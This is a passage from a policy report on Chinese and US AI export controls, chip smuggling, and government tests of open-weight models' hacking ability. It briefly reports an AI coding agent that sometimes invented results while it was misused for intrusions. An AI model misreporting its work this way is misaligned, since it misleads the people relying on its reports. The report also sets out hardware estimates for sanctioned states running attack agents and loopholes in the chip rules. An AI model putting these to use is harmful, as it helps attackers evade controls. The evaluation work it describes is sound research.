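Webster thinks fear of dissidents is unlikely to make Beijing restrict open-weight models, though Western observers often expect it to. People in China must verify their identity to get online and to use the large platforms, so the authorities could probably trace anyone who used a model to organise a protest. Running the most capable models at full capacity can also take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Webster finds cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger for restrictions. But Beijing has much less reason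 to restrict a model that causes trouble abroad than one that causes trouble at home. When an attacker used a DeepSeek model and a Chinese hacking tool against South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, as the House committees recount from public reports, Koreans bore the damage.

### From the Manus affair to a draft rule

Beijing's concern about AI exports began with the proposed sale of a company. Manus, a Chinese start-up, became famous in spring 2025 for an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks and blocked the purchase in April 2026. Manus abandoned the deal in August. Rong (2026), in *No Escape Now, China's “AI Ban” Shakes the World*, an article for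 the Chinese magazine South Wind Window, argues that the case did much to turn concern about losing technology into formal rules.

By July, officials were discussing limits on open-weight as well as closed models. They were also considering restrictions on funding for AI start-ups and making it a national security offence to steal or leak proprietary AI technology, according to a Reuters report summarised by RANE (2026), a risk consultancy. The commerce ministry reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to the Trivium China Podcast. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported companies' warnings that tighter controls would slow innovation and drive away foreign users.

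At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness". Webster points out that Xi next called for security and controllability, and that the phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed. Many foreign readers took the phrase as a decision to keep publishing open weights, but Webster concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and controllability. Webster's conclusion fits what happened three months later.

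### What Announcement No. 48 contains

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published proposed additions to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. Companies may not export banned technologies, need a licence to export restricted ones, and may freely export anything outside the catalogue, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains. The commerce ministry's official text (2026) lists 40 additions: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries would ban 14 of them and restrict 26.

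Large models can fall under the draft because of their training data. The draft would ban the export of models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", the next category down. These rules would apply regardless of a model's size, as the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian explains in *What Is the “Chinese AI Ban” About?* (2026).

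The draft would also restrict a model's core technology if the model meets any one of these tests, according to Rong:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

The computation threshold matches the one in the American rule 4E091, but many large Chinese models could fall below it because they use only a small share of their parameters on any one token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter in use for each token of training text. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion at a time, and is trained on 30 trillion tokens. Training would take about 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. The model would still need a licence because of its size. A developer could avoid the size test by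 building a smaller model, but that model would still meet the ranking test if it were good enough.

The ranking test is the hardest to apply. Different benchmarks rank models differently, so the result depends on which ranking officials choose. A model can also drop out of the top ten without changing, because competitors have released better ones. That suits a government that wants to protect its lead much better than one worried about misuse, since a model does not become less dangerous when ten better ones appear.

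There are separate tests for AI agents. Rong reports that an agent technology would be restricted if, for instance, it can break a job into at least 20 successive subtasks with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of them, or if it can handle at least 200 outside tools and pick the right one 90% of the time. High-performing agents that mainly serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure would be banned from export.

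Two further entries deal with hacking directly. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find vulnerabilities. Xie and Huang (2026), in *Commerce Ministry Explains Revision of the Export Catalogue*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that a ministry spokesperson justified the controls by citing the danger that non-state or malicious groups might attack critical systems. General-purpose models can also find vulnerabilities and write attack code. If officials applied these entries to such models, they could stop releases that the size and computation tests would allow.

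### What the draft leaves out

Foreigners could keep using Chinese models online. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China, and access through an app, a website or a programming interface falls outside the rules. The US Commerce Department took the opposite position in June, when it treated foreigners' access to Anthropic's models as something it could license.

Models that developers have already published are also exempt. The ministry promises an automatic licence to developers that want to publish a restricted model in future. In most cases, this licence lets them export the model as soon as they report. A Chinese company would need an ordinary licence to install an unpublished restricted model on a foreign customer's machines, but it could get an automatic one to install the model in its own cloud abroad, where the ministry considers the risk easier to control.

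Under the Chinese draft, a Chinese developer that wants to install a private copy of a restricted model for one foreign ministry must apply for a licence and may be refused, yet it gets a licence automatically if it publishes the model for anyone to use. The American rule 4E091 had the same imbalance, but it left publication outside its scope, while the Chinese draft treats publication as an export that is licensed automatically. Beijing could therefore tighten the conditions for publication later without writing a new system.

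Companies must already register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the listed technologies, under a rule that runs from October 16 until the revised catalogue takes effect. They must also register exports that they have begun but not finished. The rule covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and changes that put a technology's owner under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. Exporters have to report the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. These requirements suit a sale to a buyer in Singapore but not a file that anyone can download. The announcement sets out no separate approval step.

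The ministries accepted comments until November 15. By early December there was no public sign of a final catalogue, so the registration duty remained in force and the licensing tests were still a proposal.

### Which models would need a licence

Rong applied the draft to several Chinese models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but Rong places it in the world's top ten. Whether the draft would cover GLM-5.3 depends on how officials rank it, and its reported hacking ability makes a high rank plausible.

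| Model | Why the draft could restrict it | Published weights | What the developer would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Size | Yes | Nothing for the published version |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Size | Yes | Nothing for the published version |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Top-ten ranking | Yes | Nothing for the published version |
| GLM-5.3 | Possibly ranking | Yes | Nothing for the published version |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Size | No | A licence to install it on a customer's machines abroad |

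So the draft would not restrict the open-weight models in the table that foreign governments are most likely to be using now. Beijing has little choice, because it cannot retrieve the copies. The rules would affect those models' successors. To publish a new Kimi with 3 trillion parameters, Moonshot would first have to report the release and get an automatic licence, unless officials decided that the model's training data or hacking ability put it in the banned category.

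Companies may struggle to predict such a decision. An outsider can count the parameters in a published file but can't tell whether the developer trained the model on data that the state considers important. Wallstreetcn's *Two Ministries Plan to Ban or Restrict Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) reports that the ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This would help companies sell older models.

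### How strict Beijing is likely to be

Six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, which is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration. English reports called this a clearance in which the companies "obtained" rights to publish and license abroad. A closer translation of the Chinese post is that they registered without trouble and then completed their open-source release and overseas licensing. The post mentions no approval decision and does not name the models. Neither company had replied to Reuters' requests for comment.

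The speed suggests that officials were not carrying out long safety tests before letting companies publish. But two successes are a small sample, and a state-linked account chose them to calm worries that China was restricting open releases. The account had no reason to publicize a refusal, and a company told informally to wait might never mention it either.

Much of the draft makes more sense as a way to protect Chinese industry than as a way to prevent misuse. Twelve of the 40 entries cover solar panel manufacturing, which has nothing to do with cyberattacks. The duty to register foreign takeovers would cover another case like Manus. Yuyuan Tantian writes of precisely identifying and cutting off technology transfers that endanger national security, and of giving China more say over international rules. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also presents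 the proposal as part of competition with Washington. The commerce ministry denies targeting any country and calls the revision routine, noting that it has changed the catalogue many times since 2001. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say more openly that the purpose is to prevent the loss of core technologies.

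Publishing weights fits badly with that purpose, because a company that posts its best model online gives the technology to every competitor, including American ones. Beijing accepts this because it wants foreign users and influence. The draft allows for both aims by letting companies give weights to everyone while barring them from quietly selling the company, the chip designs or an unpublished model. The draft also provides for extra help with exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing can use to reward friendly governments.

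For a recipient state that relies on downloads, the October rules are so far close to a formality. The draft restricts open weights much less than the July reports had suggested, probably in part because the companies lobbied. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers who took part in the consultations, told Yuyuan Tantian that the published version took up many of the companies' concerns.

Even if registration is a formality, having developers report a release before they publish gives Beijing a last chance to ask what the model can do and to block it while that is still possible. Washington has no equivalent for open weights. Yuyuan Tantian argues that many institutions could run such checks, because testing a model for dangers costs far less than training one. Chinese developers have also shown that they can release a model gradually. Wagner and Lindblad noted in *AI Safety in China* in September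 that Zhipu had staged the release of GLM-5.3. Registration would reduce risk abroad only if officials tested models for misuse before release and counted harm to foreigners as a reason to refuse a release. Nothing published so far commits them to either.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI at the highest level twice in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to “super intelligence” dialogue amid AI tensions*. In Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China called for keeping AI under human control at all times, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury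 Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement after the talks included this promise.

Neither side announced a commitment about publishing weights. The language on human control does not cover the misuse of published weights, because an intelligence officer who uses a downloaded GLM model to break into a power company is a human in full control of the model. The incident channel could help after such an attack, for example by letting American investigators tell Beijing which Chinese model the attacker had used.

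A useful agreement between Washington and Beijing would have to apply before a model's weights are published. Each government could test its own companies' strongest models for the same few dangers, such as help with attacks on infrastructure, and hold back the weights of any that failed. They already have some common ground, since Beijing describes AI-written malicious code in its draft as a threat to all countries, and Washington chose the same computation threshold for its own rule on weights. But the American government has no clearly established power to stop an American company from publishing, and it may be unwilling to discuss limits with a country whose laboratories it accuses of copying American models. Beijing would give up some of the influence it gains from free models in return for restraint by American companies that already keep their best models closed.

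## Chip export controls and the difference between training and running a model

A state can download a model's published weights, but it has to buy, rent or smuggle every chip it uses, and the best chips depend on American technology. The United States can therefore limit what a foreign government does with AI even after a model's weights are public. Chip controls restrict training a model much more than running one. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that small and middle powers can realistically run models on their own soil but can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace, because the cost of the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year. Chip controls make training at that pace harder still, but they barely affect a state that wants to run a few copies of a model somebody else has published.

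### How many chips a copy needs

A machine that runs a model at full speed has to hold all the weights in fast memory. The memory needed is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes per weight. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits (two bytes), but after training they can compress it to 4 bits (half a byte), usually with a modest loss of quality.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts most often use as a unit of computing power, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing one copy of the model takes at least 18 chips (1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5).

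| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory for weights | Fewest 80-gigabyte chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 4 | 60 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 4 | 800 GB | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 16 | 5,600 GB | 70 |

Kimi K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, but the selection changes from token to token, so the memory must hold them all, along with the text the model is working on. Because these chips usually come in servers of eight, a sensible minimum is three servers, or 24 chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, infer from trade data an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 for servers passing through Indonesia and Malaysia. At that price, three would cost between $1.05 million and $1.35 million. Newer chips have more memory, so a single server with eight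 of Nvidia's B300s could hold the whole model. An ordinary server with enough main memory can run it without any AI chips, though slowly.

A sanctioned state could run one copy of Kimi K3 on three H100 servers, which is a small purchase by a government's standards. Running 5,000 agents at once would take far more hardware, although one copy can handle many agents' requests together. Three servers have 1,920 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 520 after loading the weights. If each agent needs 10 gigabytes to keep track of its task, about 50 agents fit. The 10 gigabytes is an assumption, and the true figure depends on the task and the software. At 50 agents per copy, the state would need 100 such installations, or 2,400 chips in 300 servers, costing $105 million to $135 million and drawing a few megawatts of power. Customs officers and intelligence agencies could notice a purchase of 300 servers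 far more easily than a purchase of three.

### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on October 7, 2022, and tightened the controls a year later. It aimed to limit China's ability to buy or make such chips. The original controls covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China a version of its chip with slower links. The slower links mattered most for training, in which thousands of chips must constantly exchange results.

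The 2023 version relied instead on *total processing performance*, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's arithmetic speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with about 15% of the H100's TPP but faster memory. Arithmetic speed usually limits training, but inference, which is running a model to produce answers, is often limited by how fast the chip can read the model's weights from memory. The Washington think tank IFP found that the H20, which the rule allowed, was about 20% faster at inference than the banned H100.

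In January 2025, the Biden administration extended chip licensing to the whole world through the AI Diffusion Rule, set out in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rule divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies faced few limits, China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained shut out, and most other countries had a national quota equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. BIS listed these quotas in its *Advanced Compute Resources*, measured in total processing performance (TPP).

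Companies could get more chips by applying for approved status. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that American and allied companies could seek a "universal" approval to build data centres in many countries, within limits on how much computing power they placed abroad. The rule also had an exception for small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s, enough for a single buyer in a middle-tier country to run about 70 copies of Kimi K3 without using any of the national quota. The Commerce Department was evidently more worried about large training clusters.

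The Trump administration withdrew the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before most of it was due to take effect, but left the restrictions on China in place. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement "in the future". The law firm O'Melveny named India, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Israel among the countries that avoided the quotas.

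No comprehensive replacement followed for eighteen months. Instead, BIS loosened one restriction on China and clarified another. From January 15, 2026, it reviewed sales of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, rather than presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include enough supply for American customers and testing by an independent American laboratory. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the change could permit exports of up to a million chips. Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. This may be partly because Beijing has been trying to do without American chips.

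In guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters needed a licence to supply companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips went. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that this requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and remained in force after that rule was withdrawn. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore couldn't buy advanced Nvidia chips without a licence, but it could still rent them from a Malaysian company.

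### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency began mapping how Chinese companies were legally renting Nvidia chips abroad after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. In November, BIS issued a rule to stop these rentals. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, according to BIS's press release.

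The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, such as Russia, Iran or North Korea. An operator that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence. Data centres already serving them have until February 17, 2027, to get one. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

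BIS set the threshold at 12 million TPP. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres count together if their networks let them work as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing one cluster between two buildings. Because the rule applies to physical chips and their use, BIS doesn't have to argue that remote access is itself an export, which was the weakest part of its case for the June order against Anthropic. Morrison Foerster still considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

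The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies building there are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including control number 4E091 on closed model weights.

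Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. If those chips each performed 10^15 operations a second without interruption, they would need more than four years to complete the 10^26 operations that both the US and Chinese governments have used to identify the largest models. Nobody will train a competitive frontier model that slowly. But 760 chips are enough for 31 of the three-server installations described above, or roughly 1,500 agents running Kimi K3. BIS writes that it wants to prevent the "training or running" of advanced models for weapons and cyberattacks, but its threshold restricts training much more than running. An Iranian customer would also face other sanctions, but a Chinese contractor might not.

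There is a larger gap in the United States itself. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can lawfully build a data centre there and use it from abroad, since no chip crosses a border. Even so, suppliers reacted to the rule quickly. According to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and data centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips.

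### How many restricted chips reach China

China offers the best indication of how well chip controls work because analysts have studied it most closely. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median, these chips made up 10% of the training capacity and 6% of the inference capacity that China acquired that year. The difference is probably because China could still legally buy the H20, which was better suited to inference than to training.

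Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, published a larger estimate in April 2026. It concluded that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same computing power) into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. Epoch used two methods, and their results overlapped substantially. The first started with allegations of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, which totalled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false reports and undetected cases. The second used the number of Chinese resellers and the size of their deals.

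Customs records offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos and colleagues report a larger mismatch with Taiwan, where China records 75 times more server imports than Taiwan records in exports to China. Most of that gap is weak evidence of illegal trade, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where they went next, so a Taiwanese server shipped legally through Malaysia also produces a mismatch. The average price of $400,000 is better evidence, since ordinary servers rarely cost that much.

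Nanos and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimate the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. If each H100 and its share of the cooling and other equipment draws about 1.4 kilowatts, that is roughly a million chips, well inside Epoch's range. The agreement offers limited reassurance because none of these analysts could count the chips directly, much of SemiAnalysis's underlying data is private, and Epoch's resale estimate borrows from earlier work at CNAS.

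Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, shows how hard it is to count even one customer's chips. Grunewald reports that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for substantially all the rest, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. The US government put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026. Smaller buyers also obtain chips despite the controls. C4ADS (2026), a research group that searched Chinese government records, identified direct acquisition by universities and research institutes as one likely route.

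Renting is harder to measure because much of it was legal and private. Megaspeed, for example, rented chips to Alibaba. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, May 2026) projected that China would own less than 5% as much computing power as the United States in 2026, but that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could increase China's computing power by more than 60%. The 60% figure is a calculation of what could be happening. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total, including rented chips, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million).

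Grunewald concludes that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's computing power. Calculations in *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the consultancy Rhodium Group, support a similar conclusion. Rhodium expects the United States to have six times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese companies can use. If Washington stopped smuggling and offshore renting and cancelled the H200 licences, the ratio would rise to twelve, which means Chinese companies could use roughly half as much computing power.

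Controls that leak this much can still hold back a country that needs millions of chips, but they are a poor way to stop a government from getting 24. Even the 2,400 chips for 5,000 agents would be less than half a percent of Epoch's median estimate of what smugglers had already moved into China. A smaller state has fewer front companies and less money than China, but it also needs far fewer shipments to get through.

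### Whether scarce chips still limit a weaker state

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that limited inference computing still constrains weaker actors after they obtain a capable model. A state with ten times the chips can run ten times as many agents, and can also let each one reason for longer, which tends to improve the results. A government with a single copy of Kimi K3 could attack a few networks at once, while a richer opponent could use thousands of agents to find and repair its own weaknesses first. On this view, chip controls are useful even when anyone can download the model.

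The argument works best for harms that grow with the number of agents, such as attacking hundreds of companies during a crisis or having a large model read an entire population's messages. It is much weaker where a small amount of computing is enough. Woodward and Rogoyski cite tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reported in March 2026 that one full attempt at a realistic simulated attack on a company's network cost about £65. The best public models completed more than half of the attack, though none finished it. At that price, a thousand attempts would cost about £65,000. Advising a weapons laboratory takes even fewer chips, because a small team of scientists can read only so many answers in a day.

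Actual attackers have not needed enormous scale either. The Chinese state-sponsored group that misused Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 targeted about thirty organisations and got into a few. Human operators made the key decisions and had to check the agent's work because it sometimes invented results, so more chips would have produced more output for them to check.

A state with few chips can make up for the shortage by running its agents for longer, if the work can wait. Fifty agents running for a year on 24 chips do as many agent-days of work as 5,000 agents do in less than four days. A spy agency looking for one flaw that would let it into a ministry may not mind the wait, unless the ministry repairs the flaw in the meantime. An army that wants to disable a rival's power grid on the first morning of a war can't spread the attack over a year, so a shortage of chips constrains it and gives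 it a strong reason to stockpile them beforehand.

### Slowing the laboratories that supply everyone else

Chip controls may limit recipient states mainly by delaying the Chinese models they download. In November 2026, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Moonshot is unlikely to lose all access to Nvidia chips. The new rule allows licences, and according to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald describes and Moonshot disputes, the company also rents banned Nvidia servers inside China.

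If the delay is real, it affects every government that relies on Kimi, including those that never tried to buy an Nvidia chip. An Iranian agency would have to use its current version of Kimi for another six months or more. But the agency could switch to a new GLM, Qwen or DeepSeek model, so the rule would hold it back only by slowing most of the leading Chinese laboratories. The rule might do so, since they all compete for the same scarce chips. However, Zhipu published GLM-5.3 while on the Entity List, and in Rhodium's strict scenario the American lead in 2030 could range from five to seventeen times, depending on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

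The chip shortage could also work against the policy. Webster observed that Chinese developers publish their weights partly because they lack the chips to serve every user themselves. A tighter shortage would delay Moonshot's next Kimi model but give the company more reason to publish its weights.

As Toner noted, better hardware and algorithms keep lowering the cost of any given ability. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) ask when this lets a developer with a fixed budget catch up with one that spends more every year. Suppose both start with effective computing power *C*. Shared improvements multiply the first developer's computing power by *a* each year, while the second's grows by a larger factor, *b*, because its spending also rises. After *t* years they have *a^t C* and *b^t C*. If *a* = 3 and *b* = 12, after three years the first developer has 27 times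 its original computing power and the second has 1,728 times.

Whether that gap in computing power matters depends on the measure of performance, *P*. The gap in results is *P*(*b^t C*) − *P*(*a^t C*). Fogelson and colleagues prove that it shrinks to zero for any measure with a ceiling, provided that performance never falls as computing power rises. For example, a model can't succeed at a particular break-in more than 100% of the time, so the poorer developer eventually comes close to the richer one. On measures without a ceiling, such as the longest task an agent can finish reliably, a gap generally remains, unless the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. The proof covers only the long run and gives no estimate of how many years catching up takes. It supports Toner's view that controls are better at protecting a lead at the frontier than at denying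 a rival a fixed ability.

The same progress weakens the November rule's threshold. If a developer matched today's Kimi K3 with a model a tenth of its size, the new weights would take 140 gigabytes at 4 bits and fit on two H100s. The 760 chips that the rule treats as insignificant could then hold 380 copies. To allow no more copies than it does now, BIS would have to lower the threshold roughly ninefold. To prevent even one copy, it would have to require a license for sales of as few as two chips, and most of the buyers would be universities, hospitals and small companies.

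## What open-weight models can do and how closely they follow the frontier

Even if chip controls delay the next Chinese model, governments keep the ones they have already downloaded. The danger depends on what those published models can do. Most of the evidence concerns hacking and comes from two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). There is much less evidence on biology.

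### The British study of July 2026

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with older closed models. For each open-weight model, the institute looked for a closed model with about the same results and counted the months between the two releases.

The institute first used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a vulnerability or breaking weak encryption. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit a junior specialist, 19 need three to ten years' experience and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Claude Opus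 4.5, which was five months older. In unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The institute also ran a longer test on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. This one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. The model starts with access to the network and has to plan and carry out the rest of the attack alone, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model for hacking even at release. The headline figure of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2,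 and DeepSeek was further behind on the long attack.

Open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times on the range for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help little if they all stalled at the same step. Actual costs may have differed because UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, and a government with its own chips would pay for hardware and electricity instead.

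The range had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that does well on it might still fail against a well-run company. But UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It gave the range less weight than the short tasks because it had few ranges and couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. It also warned that the result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

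### Kimi K3 and the jump it had not made

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. They used the same range and ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each vulnerability, the model has to write an attack that uses it. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from making V8 crash to *arbitrary code execution*, where the attacker can run any code on the target.

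Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20. On the cyber range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

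Kimi K3 came out about three months after the April jump, so this result is consistent with a lag of four to seven months. How much less capable that lag makes open-weight models depends on how fast the frontier moved in the meantime. When progress is slow, open-weight models five months behind would be nearly as good as the best closed ones. In July 2026, however, the best closed models could take over a browser's code engine, while open-weight models five months behind could not.

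The two institutes called their assessment preliminary, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. They also switched off the safeguards on the American models, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results from those models.

Those safeguards may help explain the gap. The Decoder suggests that if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, as a White House adviser alleges, the training data would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. If so, filtering a hosted model also slows the spread of its most dangerous abilities to models trained on its answers. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking than into programming, and either explanation fits the test results.

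### GLM-5.3 catches up with the spring

Z.ai closed much of the gap within two months. On September 17, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. At the end of the month, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, whose hosted models compete with open ones. In *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, Abdullahi (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as close to Mythos Preview rather than equal to it.

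Japan's AI Safety Institute has no such commercial interest, and its first results were less alarming. On October 2 it reported, based on a test of GLM-5.2, that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It then ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, where the new model scored 0.61 points out of 16, well below its predecessor. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Chinese Open AI “GLM-5.3” More Than Doubles Its Predecessor's Attack-Code Ability* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 had submitted no code for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings in its test software that controlled how the model received its own earlier reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34, which showed that the first run had greatly understated the model's ability. GLM-5.2 scored 3.37 with the same changes.

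| Model | Tested by | ExploitBench score | Tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | UK and US institutes | 24% | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | Japanese institute | 21% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | UK and US institutes | 32% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | Japanese institute | 52% | 7 |
| Best American models, July 2026 | UK and US institutes | 76% | 20 on average |

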